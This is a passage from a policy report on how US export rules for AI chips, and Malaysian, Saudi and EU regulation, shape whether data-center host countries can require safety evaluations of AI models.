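At 500,000 chips a year, filling the campus would take five years, even if every chip sold to the Emirates went there. If owners replace chips every four years, as in the Carnegie model, the first ones would need replacing before the last ones arrived. The campus would therefore depend on new American permissions for as long as it operated.

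### How Washington checks

Under the AI arrangement, which has no equivalent of the IAEA, G42 agreed to build a monitoring system for the American government. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the Emirates in breach of US export rules. He called it "unprecedented", according to TNW. G42 also runs its American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance procedures approved under US Commerce Department guidelines.

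This goes further than the 2009 agreement in one respect. Under that agreement, American inspectors can enter Emirati nuclear sites only if the IAEA fails to do its job, whereas G42's monitoring is intended for the American government from the start. However, the system was designed to show who is using the chips, not what their models can do.

Helberg suggested that the same monitoring could spread across Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centers. The Emirates signed the coalition's founding declaration in January 2026, publicly siding with the United States in the technology contest. But the declaration is a political commitment, so it gave Abu Dhabi no enforceable claim to chips. The American government still had to change its export rules before G42 could buy them freely.

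### What the July 2026 rule allows

The bureau changed those rules on July 10, 2026. It removed the Emirates from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions, one for chemical and biological items and one for missile technology. It also moved the country into Group A:5, which gets the most generous treatment, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). TNW notes that the Emirates had shared their old tier with China and Yemen, and now share one with India, South Korea and European states.

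The move would normally also have ended licensing for AI chips. Since May 2025, the bureau had enforced its worldwide license requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Emirates had just left the group that kept them covered, so the bureau named them specifically to keep the requirement in place, and exempted a list of buyers.

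| Buyer in the Emirates | Does it need a license for advanced AI chips? | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, the state-backed investor | Yes, but the bureau intends to review applications favorably | Does not apply |
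| Everyone else | Yes, unless the bureau adds the buyer to the list | Does not apply |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. It does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. An Emirati ministry could equip its own laboratory for testing AI models without asking Washington, but a state-owned company would need permission to do the same. The American list also omits some important developers, including Anthropic, although Microsoft has offered Anthropic's models from the Emirates.

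The American companies also got broader access to controlled goods than the Emirati ones. They and the government agencies can use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers many other controlled goods, such as the thermal cameras used to guard a data center. G42 and Core42 can buy only advanced computing products this way.

A company that wants to join the list applies to the bureau. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Emirati government has no formal part in the decision, even though the company would operate on its territory.

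Being on the list does not remove the separate American controls on particular users and uses. One is the November 2026 control on data centers with large Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster places in the part of the regulations that the July rule did not change. If G42 or Microsoft rented a large cluster in Abu Dhabi to Alibaba, new chips for that cluster would need a license, even if Alibaba had passed an Emirati safety test.

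### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 have 270 days of license-free access. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or get a new approval. The bureau did not define the term, which could refer to a company's headquarters, place of incorporation or ownership.

Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report of July 15, relayed news from The Wall Street Journal that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By early September, executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarized. Another option was to create a new entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks. That is the latest public account, and as of early December no sale is known to have followed.

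Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, but Washington evidently wanted more than American minority investors.

G42 could also remain an Emirati company and apply again. With 30 days for the decision and five for the bureau to notify the company, G42 would need to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer in time. If the approval lapsed, it would need a license for each new delivery. It could probably keep running the chips it already had, because the rule covers exports and transfers and includes no right to demand chips back. But it might need a license to transfer them to another company, and it could not be sure of replacing them.

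American ownership would give G42 less security than TNW suggests. TNW argues that ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing. The eight American companies' status has no expiry date, but it depends on a list that the bureau can shorten. G42 would also still be subject to the controls on Chinese customers.

The change would give the American government authority over G42 as an American company, in addition to its control over the chips. Abu Dhabi could still regulate what happens in buildings on its territory, but it would lose its most direct way of influencing a large operator, the control of G42 by the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon. He can now privately ask the company to test every model before serving it, for example. After the change, Abu Dhabi would have to require this through a law or a permit condition, and American shareholders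 could oppose it.

### The stated reasons and the objections

The bureau gave military reasons first: decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the Emirates' designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It did not describe that role. It also called the Emirates the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Freifeld adds that the rule creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

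The bureau also cited as a reason the Emirates' record of protecting technology, including their system for controlling sensitive trade and the presence of an American export control officer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also lists Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology among the grounds for the change. These are assurances in the ordinary sense, since Abu Dhabi promised to stop goods from being diverted and Washington relaxed its controls in exchange.

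Critics doubt that the promises are good enough. Security hawks in Washington argue that chips sold to the Gulf could reach China, and some Pentagon officials doubted in 2025 that G42 would break with China completely. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the Emirati foreign trade minister, dismissed these concerns in July 2026. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, considered some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

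Some of the commentary on the rule was too broad. Squire Patton Boggs points out that the rule widens access to exceptions but leaves the underlying license requirements in place. An unlisted Emirati company still needs a license for advanced chips.

The other main objection concerns the Trump family's business. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the promise of favorable treatment for MGX and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Democrats had already asked at the February hearing about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon that had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg denied that the purchase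 had won the Emirates technology they could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no authority has found improper conduct.

If the critics were right, the Emirates would have influence in Washington that other hosts could not gain by offering land and electricity. That influence would also be a poor basis for safety conditions, because a later administration might distrust any concession won through it.

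### What the Emirates obtained

The Emirates got access to chips, but in the public terms they got less security of supply than they had obtained for nuclear fuel.

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | Chip rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Agreement between two governments | American regulation |
| Duration | 30 years | 270 days for G42 and Core42, no end date for other listed buyers |
| Supply | The United States must try to ensure reliable fuel | No promise |
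| Commercial advantage | The United States may not seek one by withholding certain consents | G42 and Core42 must become American or apply again |
| Better terms for a neighbor | The Emirates can ask for details and talks | No such clause |
| Power to change it | Both governments together | The United States alone |

The American government can also change the chip rule quickly. Such export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security used that exemption to help the Emirates in July 2026, and it could use it to remove G42 from the list just as fast. The penalties for tolerating evasion that the bureau announced in November include a downgrade, so the Emirates could also lose their place in Group A:5.

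The unpublished parts of the framework might contain firmer promises, but probably not a binding guarantee of chips for G42, since G42's executives are discussing the sale of a majority stake to keep the chips coming.

None of the public terms requires anyone to test what a model can do. The July rule covers who receives chips and whether they might pass them on. The diffusion rule came closer to requiring tests, with its "safety and security mitigations" and its control on model weights, but a developer with an approved customer could have met that control without evaluating the model.

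The July rule does not forbid the Emirates from adding their own test. Abu Dhabi could require Microsoft, OpenAI and the six other American companies on the list to have their models evaluated before serving them from the campus, and no company would automatically lose access to chips by agreeing. The risk is that the requirement would annoy officials in Washington, from whom G42 needs a favorable decision by April 2027.

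Whether the July rule shows leverage depends on what the Emirates could have withheld. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The timing suggests he thought Abu Dhabi's help had strengthened its case. But the Emirates were under Iranian attack and could hardly have threatened to stop cooperating with the country helping to defend them. As far as military cooperation is concerned, the rule looks more like a reward for alignment than a result of leverage.

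Investment gave the Emirates more to bargain with. Abu Dhabi has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and could slow its spending without endangering its own defense. In July, the month Washington eased the controls, Al Zeyoudi said the investment was ahead of schedule. No public evidence shows that the Emirates threatened to withhold the money, though American officials could see its connection to the controls without a threat.

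So the easing probably reflects both, and little of Abu Dhabi's leverage seems to have come from hosting data centers. The bureau did not mention Emirati electricity, land or speed of construction among its reasons. It wrote that license-free access should not compromise the building of digital infrastructure in the United States, which suggests that it saw foreign data centers partly as competition. The companies that want the campus may value it much more than the American government does. But the government decides on chip exports, and Abu Dhabi used its influence with the government to get more chips. Any demand for model evaluations would have competed with that request.

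## States that host both sides: Malaysia and Saudi Arabia

G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers to get American chips, which left the Emirati government with no Chinese developer to test at the country's largest AI sites. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia have kept working with both sides. American cloud companies are building in both countries, Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia, and Huawei runs a cloud service from Riyadh. Either government could in principle give an American and a Chinese company the same safety test.

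### Johor's data centers and their tenants

Most of Malaysia's new data centers are in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. The country has approved 117, of which 55 were operating in November 2026, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). At full load, all 117 would draw about 23,500 megawatts, more than peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024. Operators will probably not build all of that capacity. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former project manager who said operators contract for large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, accepting that they may pay a penalty if they don't use it.

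The industry still matters a great deal to the government. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment, or 35.2% of the national total. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about 38 billion each.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in their own data centers in Malaysia, while Chinese companies more often rent. ByteDance has been one of the largest tenants in Johor. DayOne, one of the state's largest data center landlords, began as the overseas arm of the Chinese operator GDS and later moved its headquarters to Singapore.

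The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing AI training data and used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster could have done about 5 × 10^24 operations in two months at 40% of full speed. That is a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold used earlier as an example, so a duty to report training runs above that threshold would not have covered it.

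The New York Times reported a more complicated case, which Tan summarizes. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If Malaysia had wanted to test the model on those chips, it would have had to go through both YTL and Speedmatrix to reach Alibaba, and neither necessarily knew what the model could do.

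### The Huawei project and the chip permits

In May 2025, Malaysia briefly looked as if it might offer Chinese chips alongside American ones. On May 19, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI servers by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Six days earlier, BIS had warned companies around the world that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed to the announcement as a sign that Chinese technology was spreading.

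Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. The trade ministry then said the project was a private venture that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

No public evidence shows that Washington demanded the retraction, and the deputy minister may have overstated the government's part in a private deal. But the government was trying to secure access to Nvidia's chips and lower American tariffs, so it had little to gain from defending 3,000 servers that might endanger both.

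Two months later, Malaysia put its own controls on American chips. Since July 14, 2025, exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. Malaysia acted under pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

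The permit rule stops chips from leaving Malaysia without the government's knowledge, but it doesn't cover a chip that stays in Johor and is used by a customer in Hangzhou. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani made the same distinction in November 2026, when he said Malaysia had to make sure that restricted chips were imported for domestic use and not for re-export. Alibaba's work in Johor counted as domestic use under that definition.

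### From Chinese buyers to Chinese tenants

American law also treated buying chips differently from renting them. A Chinese company can buy servers through a foreign subsidiary or rent computing from a non-Chinese owner. On May 31, 2026, BIS addressed purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

Since November 2023, the bureau had required a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or with a parent there, even if the buyer was somewhere else. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide one. Four months later the bureau stopped enforcing most of the diffusion rule, and exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*).

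BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still applied. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore needs a license to buy the same chips that a Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft could then buy without one. Quartz (2026) reported that the concern was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end processors through their operations in countries like Malaysia. The guidance did not recover any chips they had acquired that way. Genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing installed hardware until further notice.

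Renting remained possible until the rule of November 19. BIS (2026) presented that rule as bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units of the bureau's measure of computing power, so its threshold of 12 million is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A Chinese customer renting 300 servers with eight H100s each would be at more than three times the threshold. A smaller customer could stay below it and still run a strong open-weight model for many users.

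The November rule also put Malaysian companies at a disadvantage to their American competitors, because its license requirement for Malaysia largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than YTL can. This leaves the Malaysian government with less influence over the companies that operate its data centers, because it can pressure a Malaysian conglomerate in ways that it cannot pressure Microsoft.

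### How Malaysia enforced an American blacklist

On November 12, 2026, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law to use if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers. By November 24, the United States had put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on the Entity List. Malaysian law had not changed, but Malaysia's investment authority was preparing to tell every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

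American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law extremely seriously and welcomes government scrutiny.

Malaysia's advice went further than the American listing by covering floor space and services, and it shows that a host can act within days once it has a reason to. The investment authority can reach all the operators at once. It also seems to know who the tenants are, since the trade ministry used its records to correct the American list. The ministry said that one of the three companies listed under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor an operator or tenant there. The government could use the same records and a similar letter to shut out a company whose model had failed a safety test.

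Malaysia may soon collect more information. Johari said on November 12 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a site, where it is and how many AI chips it will hold. Officials would also need the names of customers and the models they serve to find out whose model was running, but Johari did not mention collecting these.

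The American rule and the smuggling investigation have already frightened investors. Banking executives said on November 13, six days before the rule took effect, that lenders had slowed or halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Mustaffa's former project manager thought that up to half of the capacity that customers had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Others in the industry expected less damage, because Malaysian sites also serve social media and online shopping.

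### The trade agreement that is not in force

The trade agreement that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on October 26, 2025, would make much of this cooperation mandatory. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process, and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not undermine them. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting its citizens' and companies' dealings with anyone on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it administers its export controls, but it does not promise to supply any chips.

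Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) reads the article more narrowly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says Article 5.2 provides only for cooperation on sensitive goods and technology, and that Malaysian law governs how the country carries it out. The article does leave the method to Malaysia, but "align with all" is a stronger commitment than the ministry's summary suggests.

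Article 3.4 matters more for model testing. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or provide access to a particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. An evaluator who questions a finished model through its normal interface would need none of these. But a serious test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons might need a version without safeguards, and the developer could argue that providing it would mean giving access to a particular technology.

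An exception in the article lets a regulator require a company to make source code or an algorithm available for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, as long as the regulator guards against disclosure. Malaysia could probably use this to examine one model after an incident. A standing rule that every frontier model must be examined before it enters service would be harder to justify. The exception also does not mention model weights. The trade ministry again takes a broad view, saying Malaysia keeps the right to obtain information or technology when it needs it for law enforcement, national security, financial audits or official investigations.

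Article 3.4 of the agreement protects only American companies, so Malaysia could demand the weights of a closed Chinese model but not those of a closed American one. A test that relied on access to weights therefore could not apply equally to both, but a test through the normal interface could. The agreement also forbids measures that discriminate against American digital services, but using the same test for both countries' models would not discriminate. A footnote recognizes Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest.

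None of these articles binds Malaysia yet. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs at the center of the deal on February 20, 2026, and Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the deal "no longer applicable" in March, but neither government had given written notice to end it. The agreement was still unratified in June, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July, Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

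The tariff negotiations have continued regardless. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported on November 26 that the two governments would keep talking until the first quarter of 2027. Washington had mentioned a range of 18% to 25%, and Malaysia wanted a total of no more than the 19% in the agreement. Malaysia exported goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit to the United States in 2024. If the higher rate applied to all of them, the difference would be:

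198.65 billion × (0.25 − 0.19) ≈ 11.9 billion ringgit a year

This is an upper limit, since some goods would be exempt and importers would pay part of the cost. Even so, it shows why Malaysia follows American export controls though no treaty obliges it to. The United States can punish Malaysia through its electronics factories as well as its data centers, so Malaysia could lose much more than the chips for one site if a safety condition irritated Washington.

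### Huawei's cloud and Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has kept its Chinese and American technology in different companies. Huawei opened a cloud region, a group of data centers that serve one area, in Riyadh in September 2023, after promising to invest $400 million over five years. Alibaba sells cloud services through a joint venture with the Saudi telecom company stc. Amazon committed $5.3 billion to data centers in the kingdom, and Google announced a partnership with the sovereign wealth fund in 2024, according to the AI news site Transformer.

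War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) makes the best case that Huawei's presence helped Saudi buyers bargain. The Biden administration planned new reporting and identity checks for foreign customers of American clouds, which made buyers expect delays. Saudi data rules already favored storing government and other regulated data within the country, and Huawei had a working site there that faced fewer American reviews. Procurement teams could use that alternative to press American companies for better prices, firmer timetables and local storage. The article finds no documented wave of customers moving to Huawei, and it names no contract in which an American company made concessions. Its account is plausible, but the concessions it describes are commercial, and a buyer in a hurry to get computing would have had no reason to ask for a safety test that took longer.

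Chinese models also reach Saudi Arabia without a Chinese cloud. Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's open-weight models in its own data center. The government would have to impose any test on Aramco, which it owns, and that should be easier than imposing it on DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

Saudi companies have offered to give up Chinese partners when their access to American chips was at risk. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-backed electronics manufacturer, said the company would divest from China if the United States asked it to. Transformer reported later that year that Saudi Arabia was taking steps to limit its involvement with Chinese companies to satisfy American security concerns.

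Humain, the state AI company launched in May 2025, has made the most important of these promises. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, reportedly pledged that it would not buy Huawei equipment. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, the same number as G42, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms with its announcement. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, while Humain planned to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Humain will need many more US approvals to reach that target, so it has good reason to keep its promise.

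Humain's pledge to avoid Huawei equipment does not bind the rest of the country, so Huawei can still sell cloud services to other Saudi customers. This has let Saudi Arabia host both American and Chinese providers, but it also makes a common safety condition harder to arrange. A condition in Humain's contracts would cover the American companies that work with Humain but not Huawei or Alibaba. Only a national law or a permit required for all data centers would cover both groups.

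In April 2025, however, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers in the kingdom under another country's law. This would attract customers who worry about Saudi access to their data, but Saudi Arabia would give up in advance part of its territorial authority over American and Chinese companies.

### The conditions Malaysia and Saudi Arabia set themselves

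Both governments have set terms for data center companies, and some of those terms apply regardless of nationality.

| Host | Condition | Who has to meet it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit to export, transship or transit American AI chips | Anyone moving the chips | Enforcing American export controls |
| Malaysia | Advice to shut out seven listed companies | Data center operators | Avoiding American penalties |
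| Malaysia | Disclosure of operators, locations and chip numbers (under consideration) | Companies planning data centers | Monitoring chip use |
| Malaysia | Environmental conditions and screening for power and water use | Companies planning data centers | Protecting local resources |
| Saudi Arabia | Local storage of government and other regulated data | Cloud companies and their customers | Control over data |
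| Saudi Arabia | A regional headquarters in the kingdom | Foreign companies seeking government contracts | Jobs and investment |

None of these conditions concerns what a model can do. Both countries have published voluntary guidelines on AI ethics. Malaysia's digital ministry began work on a general AI bill in 2025, which could include a binding test.

The conditions on resources and headquarters are the most encouraging precedents, because the hosts chose them for their own reasons. In 2024, a Johor state committee rejected almost 30% of the data center applications it received in its first months, largely to protect water and power supplies, but investment kept growing. Saudi Arabia's headquarters rule, in force since January 2024, treats American and Chinese companies alike and gives those that comply access to government contracts. If a company's regional office employs more than a few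 dozen senior staff, complying costs more than the $5 million a year assumed earlier for a safety audit.

A host may find it easier to defend conditions on water use than a requirement to evaluate models. Residents of Johor notice when they lose running water, and the state government is accountable to them. Few voters would notice if a data center serving customers in Singapore or Shanghai ran an untested model.

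### What China offers and what it asks

China mainly offers hosts infrastructure that they can get sooner or with less scrutiny. In the Gulf this has meant Huawei's cloud, and elsewhere it includes construction and finance. Kenya is building a 5,000-acre technology city outside Nairobi with Chinese funding, and the Chinese company Range IDC has committed $5 billion to a data center in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, according to GZERO Media (2026). Chinese developers also give away the weights of strong models, which a host can use without any agreement.

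Because China is short of advanced chips, these offers are worth less to a host that wants frontier computing.

Beijing's public requests have mainly concerned American restrictions. On May 21, 2025, two days after the Huawei announcement in Malaysia, China's commerce ministry warned that any organization or person who enforced or helped enforce the American measures against Chinese AI chips might be breaking Chinese law. In November 2025 the ministry expressed "grave concerns" about Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States and asked Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. Obeying one government's rule can therefore expose a host's companies to penalties from the other. The American threat has had more effect so far, because a Malaysian data center can lose its chips within months, whereas Beijing has not said what it would do to a country that complies with Washington.

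Neither request would prevent a host from testing Chinese models. Chinese companies are used to official checks, since Chinese law requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Those assessments deal largely with political content and would not replace a test of whether a model helps people make weapons. Still, a developer that has been through one is unlikely to be surprised by a government test. It might object more to evaluators with ties to Washington.

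### Does rivalry help the host?

Competition between the blocs could help a host if each bloc fears losing the country to the other and offers better terms. Transformer warned in 2024, for example, that Arab countries might form closer ties with China if Washington blocked chip exports. But each bloc might instead demand that the host exclude its rival as a condition of supplying its technology, in which case the host would have to choose a side before it could bargain.

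The Saudi evidence fits the first account for ordinary cloud services, which Huawei, Alibaba, Amazon and Google can all provide. A ministry that dislikes one offer can take another. The second account fits advanced chips, which have one main source. Humain gave up Huawei to get them, and Malaysia backed away from the Ascend project within a day. Washington risks little by asking for Huawei's exclusion, since Huawei could not supply enough chips to fill either Humain's planned 1.9 gigawatts or G42's data centers.

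The November rule has weakened the first account in Malaysia. Suppose again that a project is worth $400 million to the host, and that refusing it costs $100 million because another tenant would take the power a year later. If that tenant was Chinese and can no longer rent American chips, the loss from refusing rises toward $400 million. Malaysia would then need to value a safety condition up to four times as highly before it could credibly turn an American company away.

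American companies would also benefit from the empty space, because sites with approved power and no tenant could open quickly. By the Carnegie figures, opening 100 megawatts six months sooner is worth $353 million. Malaysia could ask for an evaluation in exchange for one of those power connections. But the owners of half-finished buildings will want tenants as soon as possible and will press the government not to add any requirement that might send Microsoft or Google to Indonesia or Thailand.

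If excluding Chinese companies leaves only American ones as large customers in Johor's AI data centers, a test that applies to everyone at those sites will in practice apply mainly to American companies, even if its wording is neutral. Malaysia could reach Chinese models as well by making the test a condition of government purchasing, which Article 3.4 of the trade agreement does not cover.

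## Setting terms together: the European Union and proposals for common rules

A host that is alone in demanding a safety evaluation may lose the project to a neighbor. The risk is lower if several hosts make the same demand, because the provider has fewer places to go. How many would have to join depends on how burdensome the demand is for the provider and how quickly it could find a site elsewhere.

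### When one host is stricter than the others

The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose ten countries each offer a tenth of the sites that would suit a provider looking for 100 MW. Some of them require a demanding evaluation that costs the provider $240 million, mostly through delay and the risk that the model fails. If every other site were free of the condition, switching would take three months. The wait grows as those sites become scarcer, and doubles when half of them are gone. On the Carnegie figures used earlier, a month's delay costs about $59 million. If a share s of the sites carries the condition, moving costs:

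3 × $59 million ÷ (1 − s)

| Hosts with the condition | Wait for a site without it | Cost of moving | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 3.3 months | $197 million | Moves |
| 2 of 10 | 3.8 months | $221 million | Moves |
| 3 of 10 | 4.3 months | $253 million | Stays |
| 5 of 10 | 6 months | $354 million | Stays |

A provider no longer benefits from moving once slightly more than a quarter of the sites carry the condition. The first two hosts to adopt it lose the project, but when a third adopts it, all three keep the project, so no host wants to go first. The hosts could avoid this problem by signing an agreement that takes effect only when countries with 30% of the sites have joined.

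A host can impose a cheap condition without such an agreement. In this example, a provider would pay the $42 million assumed earlier for audits even if only one host required them. But this result depends on the three-month wait. If a neighbor has finished, empty buildings, as Johor may soon have, the provider can move almost at once, and even the audits might drive it away until those buildings fill up.

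American sites are the bigger problem. Suppose the United States has three-quarters of the sites open to a new tenant, the same as its share of advanced AI computing. If every other country adopted the condition, moving to an American site would cost $177 million ÷ 0.75, or $236 million, and the provider would still leave. Hosts abroad could jointly impose the condition without losing the provider only if American sites were harder to get than assumed here. Local opposition and crowded grids may be making them so.

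A government can avoid much of this by applying its condition to any provider that serves customers in its market. A provider that moves its chips from Johor to Batam would still have to meet Europe's conditions to serve European customers.

### The European Union's rule for developers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters or computers. The EU hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it could hardly have based such a rule on hosting.

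The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The 16,000-chip cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 would take about 18 days to perform that many operations at 40% of full speed.

A developer of such a model has four main duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

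The security duty gives the EU some say over data centers that other states host, if the providers using them serve the European market. If OpenAI served such a model to Europeans from Abu Dhabi, European law would require adequate security in the Abu Dhabi building. The EU couldn't send an inspector there without Emirati consent, but it could demand documents from OpenAI and fine the company if the documents were unsatisfactory.

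Chinese developers have the same duties. The act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not models with systemic risk, so a large open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek would also need an evaluation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order would not affect downloaded copies of an open model. A fine would also be hard to collect from a Chinese company with no European assets.

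The penalties are serious for a company that earns a lot in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about 36 times the $42 million for audits.

### Enforcement and the code of practice

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can request information, test a model itself and require changes.

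*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the office was still preparing for this work in the summer. The office was buying outside technical help with five kinds of systemic risk, and had hired METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to support its methods for assessing loss of control. The paper's evidence stops on July 30, three days before the power to fine was due to begin, so it doesn't cover how the Commission has used that power.

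A code of practice that the EU published in 2025 details what a good evaluation involves. It is the most detailed part of the European system, but it applies only to companies that volunteer, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. A developer can rely on the code to show that it is complying with the act. But only a formal European technical standard would give the developer a legal presumption of compliance, and as of July no such standard existed for general-purpose models.

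Most of the large American developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The act sets the same rules for American and Chinese companies, but most of the large American ones accepted the code's detailed version of them, while the Chinese companies kept to the general duties.

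Whether European rules improve models elsewhere depends on what a developer has to change. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. The first, which they attribute to Christoph (2026), is that European privacy law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild the systems that handle data and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. On this view, an AI company can instead sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. The second view, from Iradukunda (2025), is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

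Both could be right about different duties. If a developer tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, the test and any safeguard added because of it would probably protect users in Malaysia as well. An incident report sent to the EU would not reach the Malaysian government unless Malaysia asked for a copy. A host with little leverage could make receiving a copy its condition, since the developer would already have written the report.

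### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

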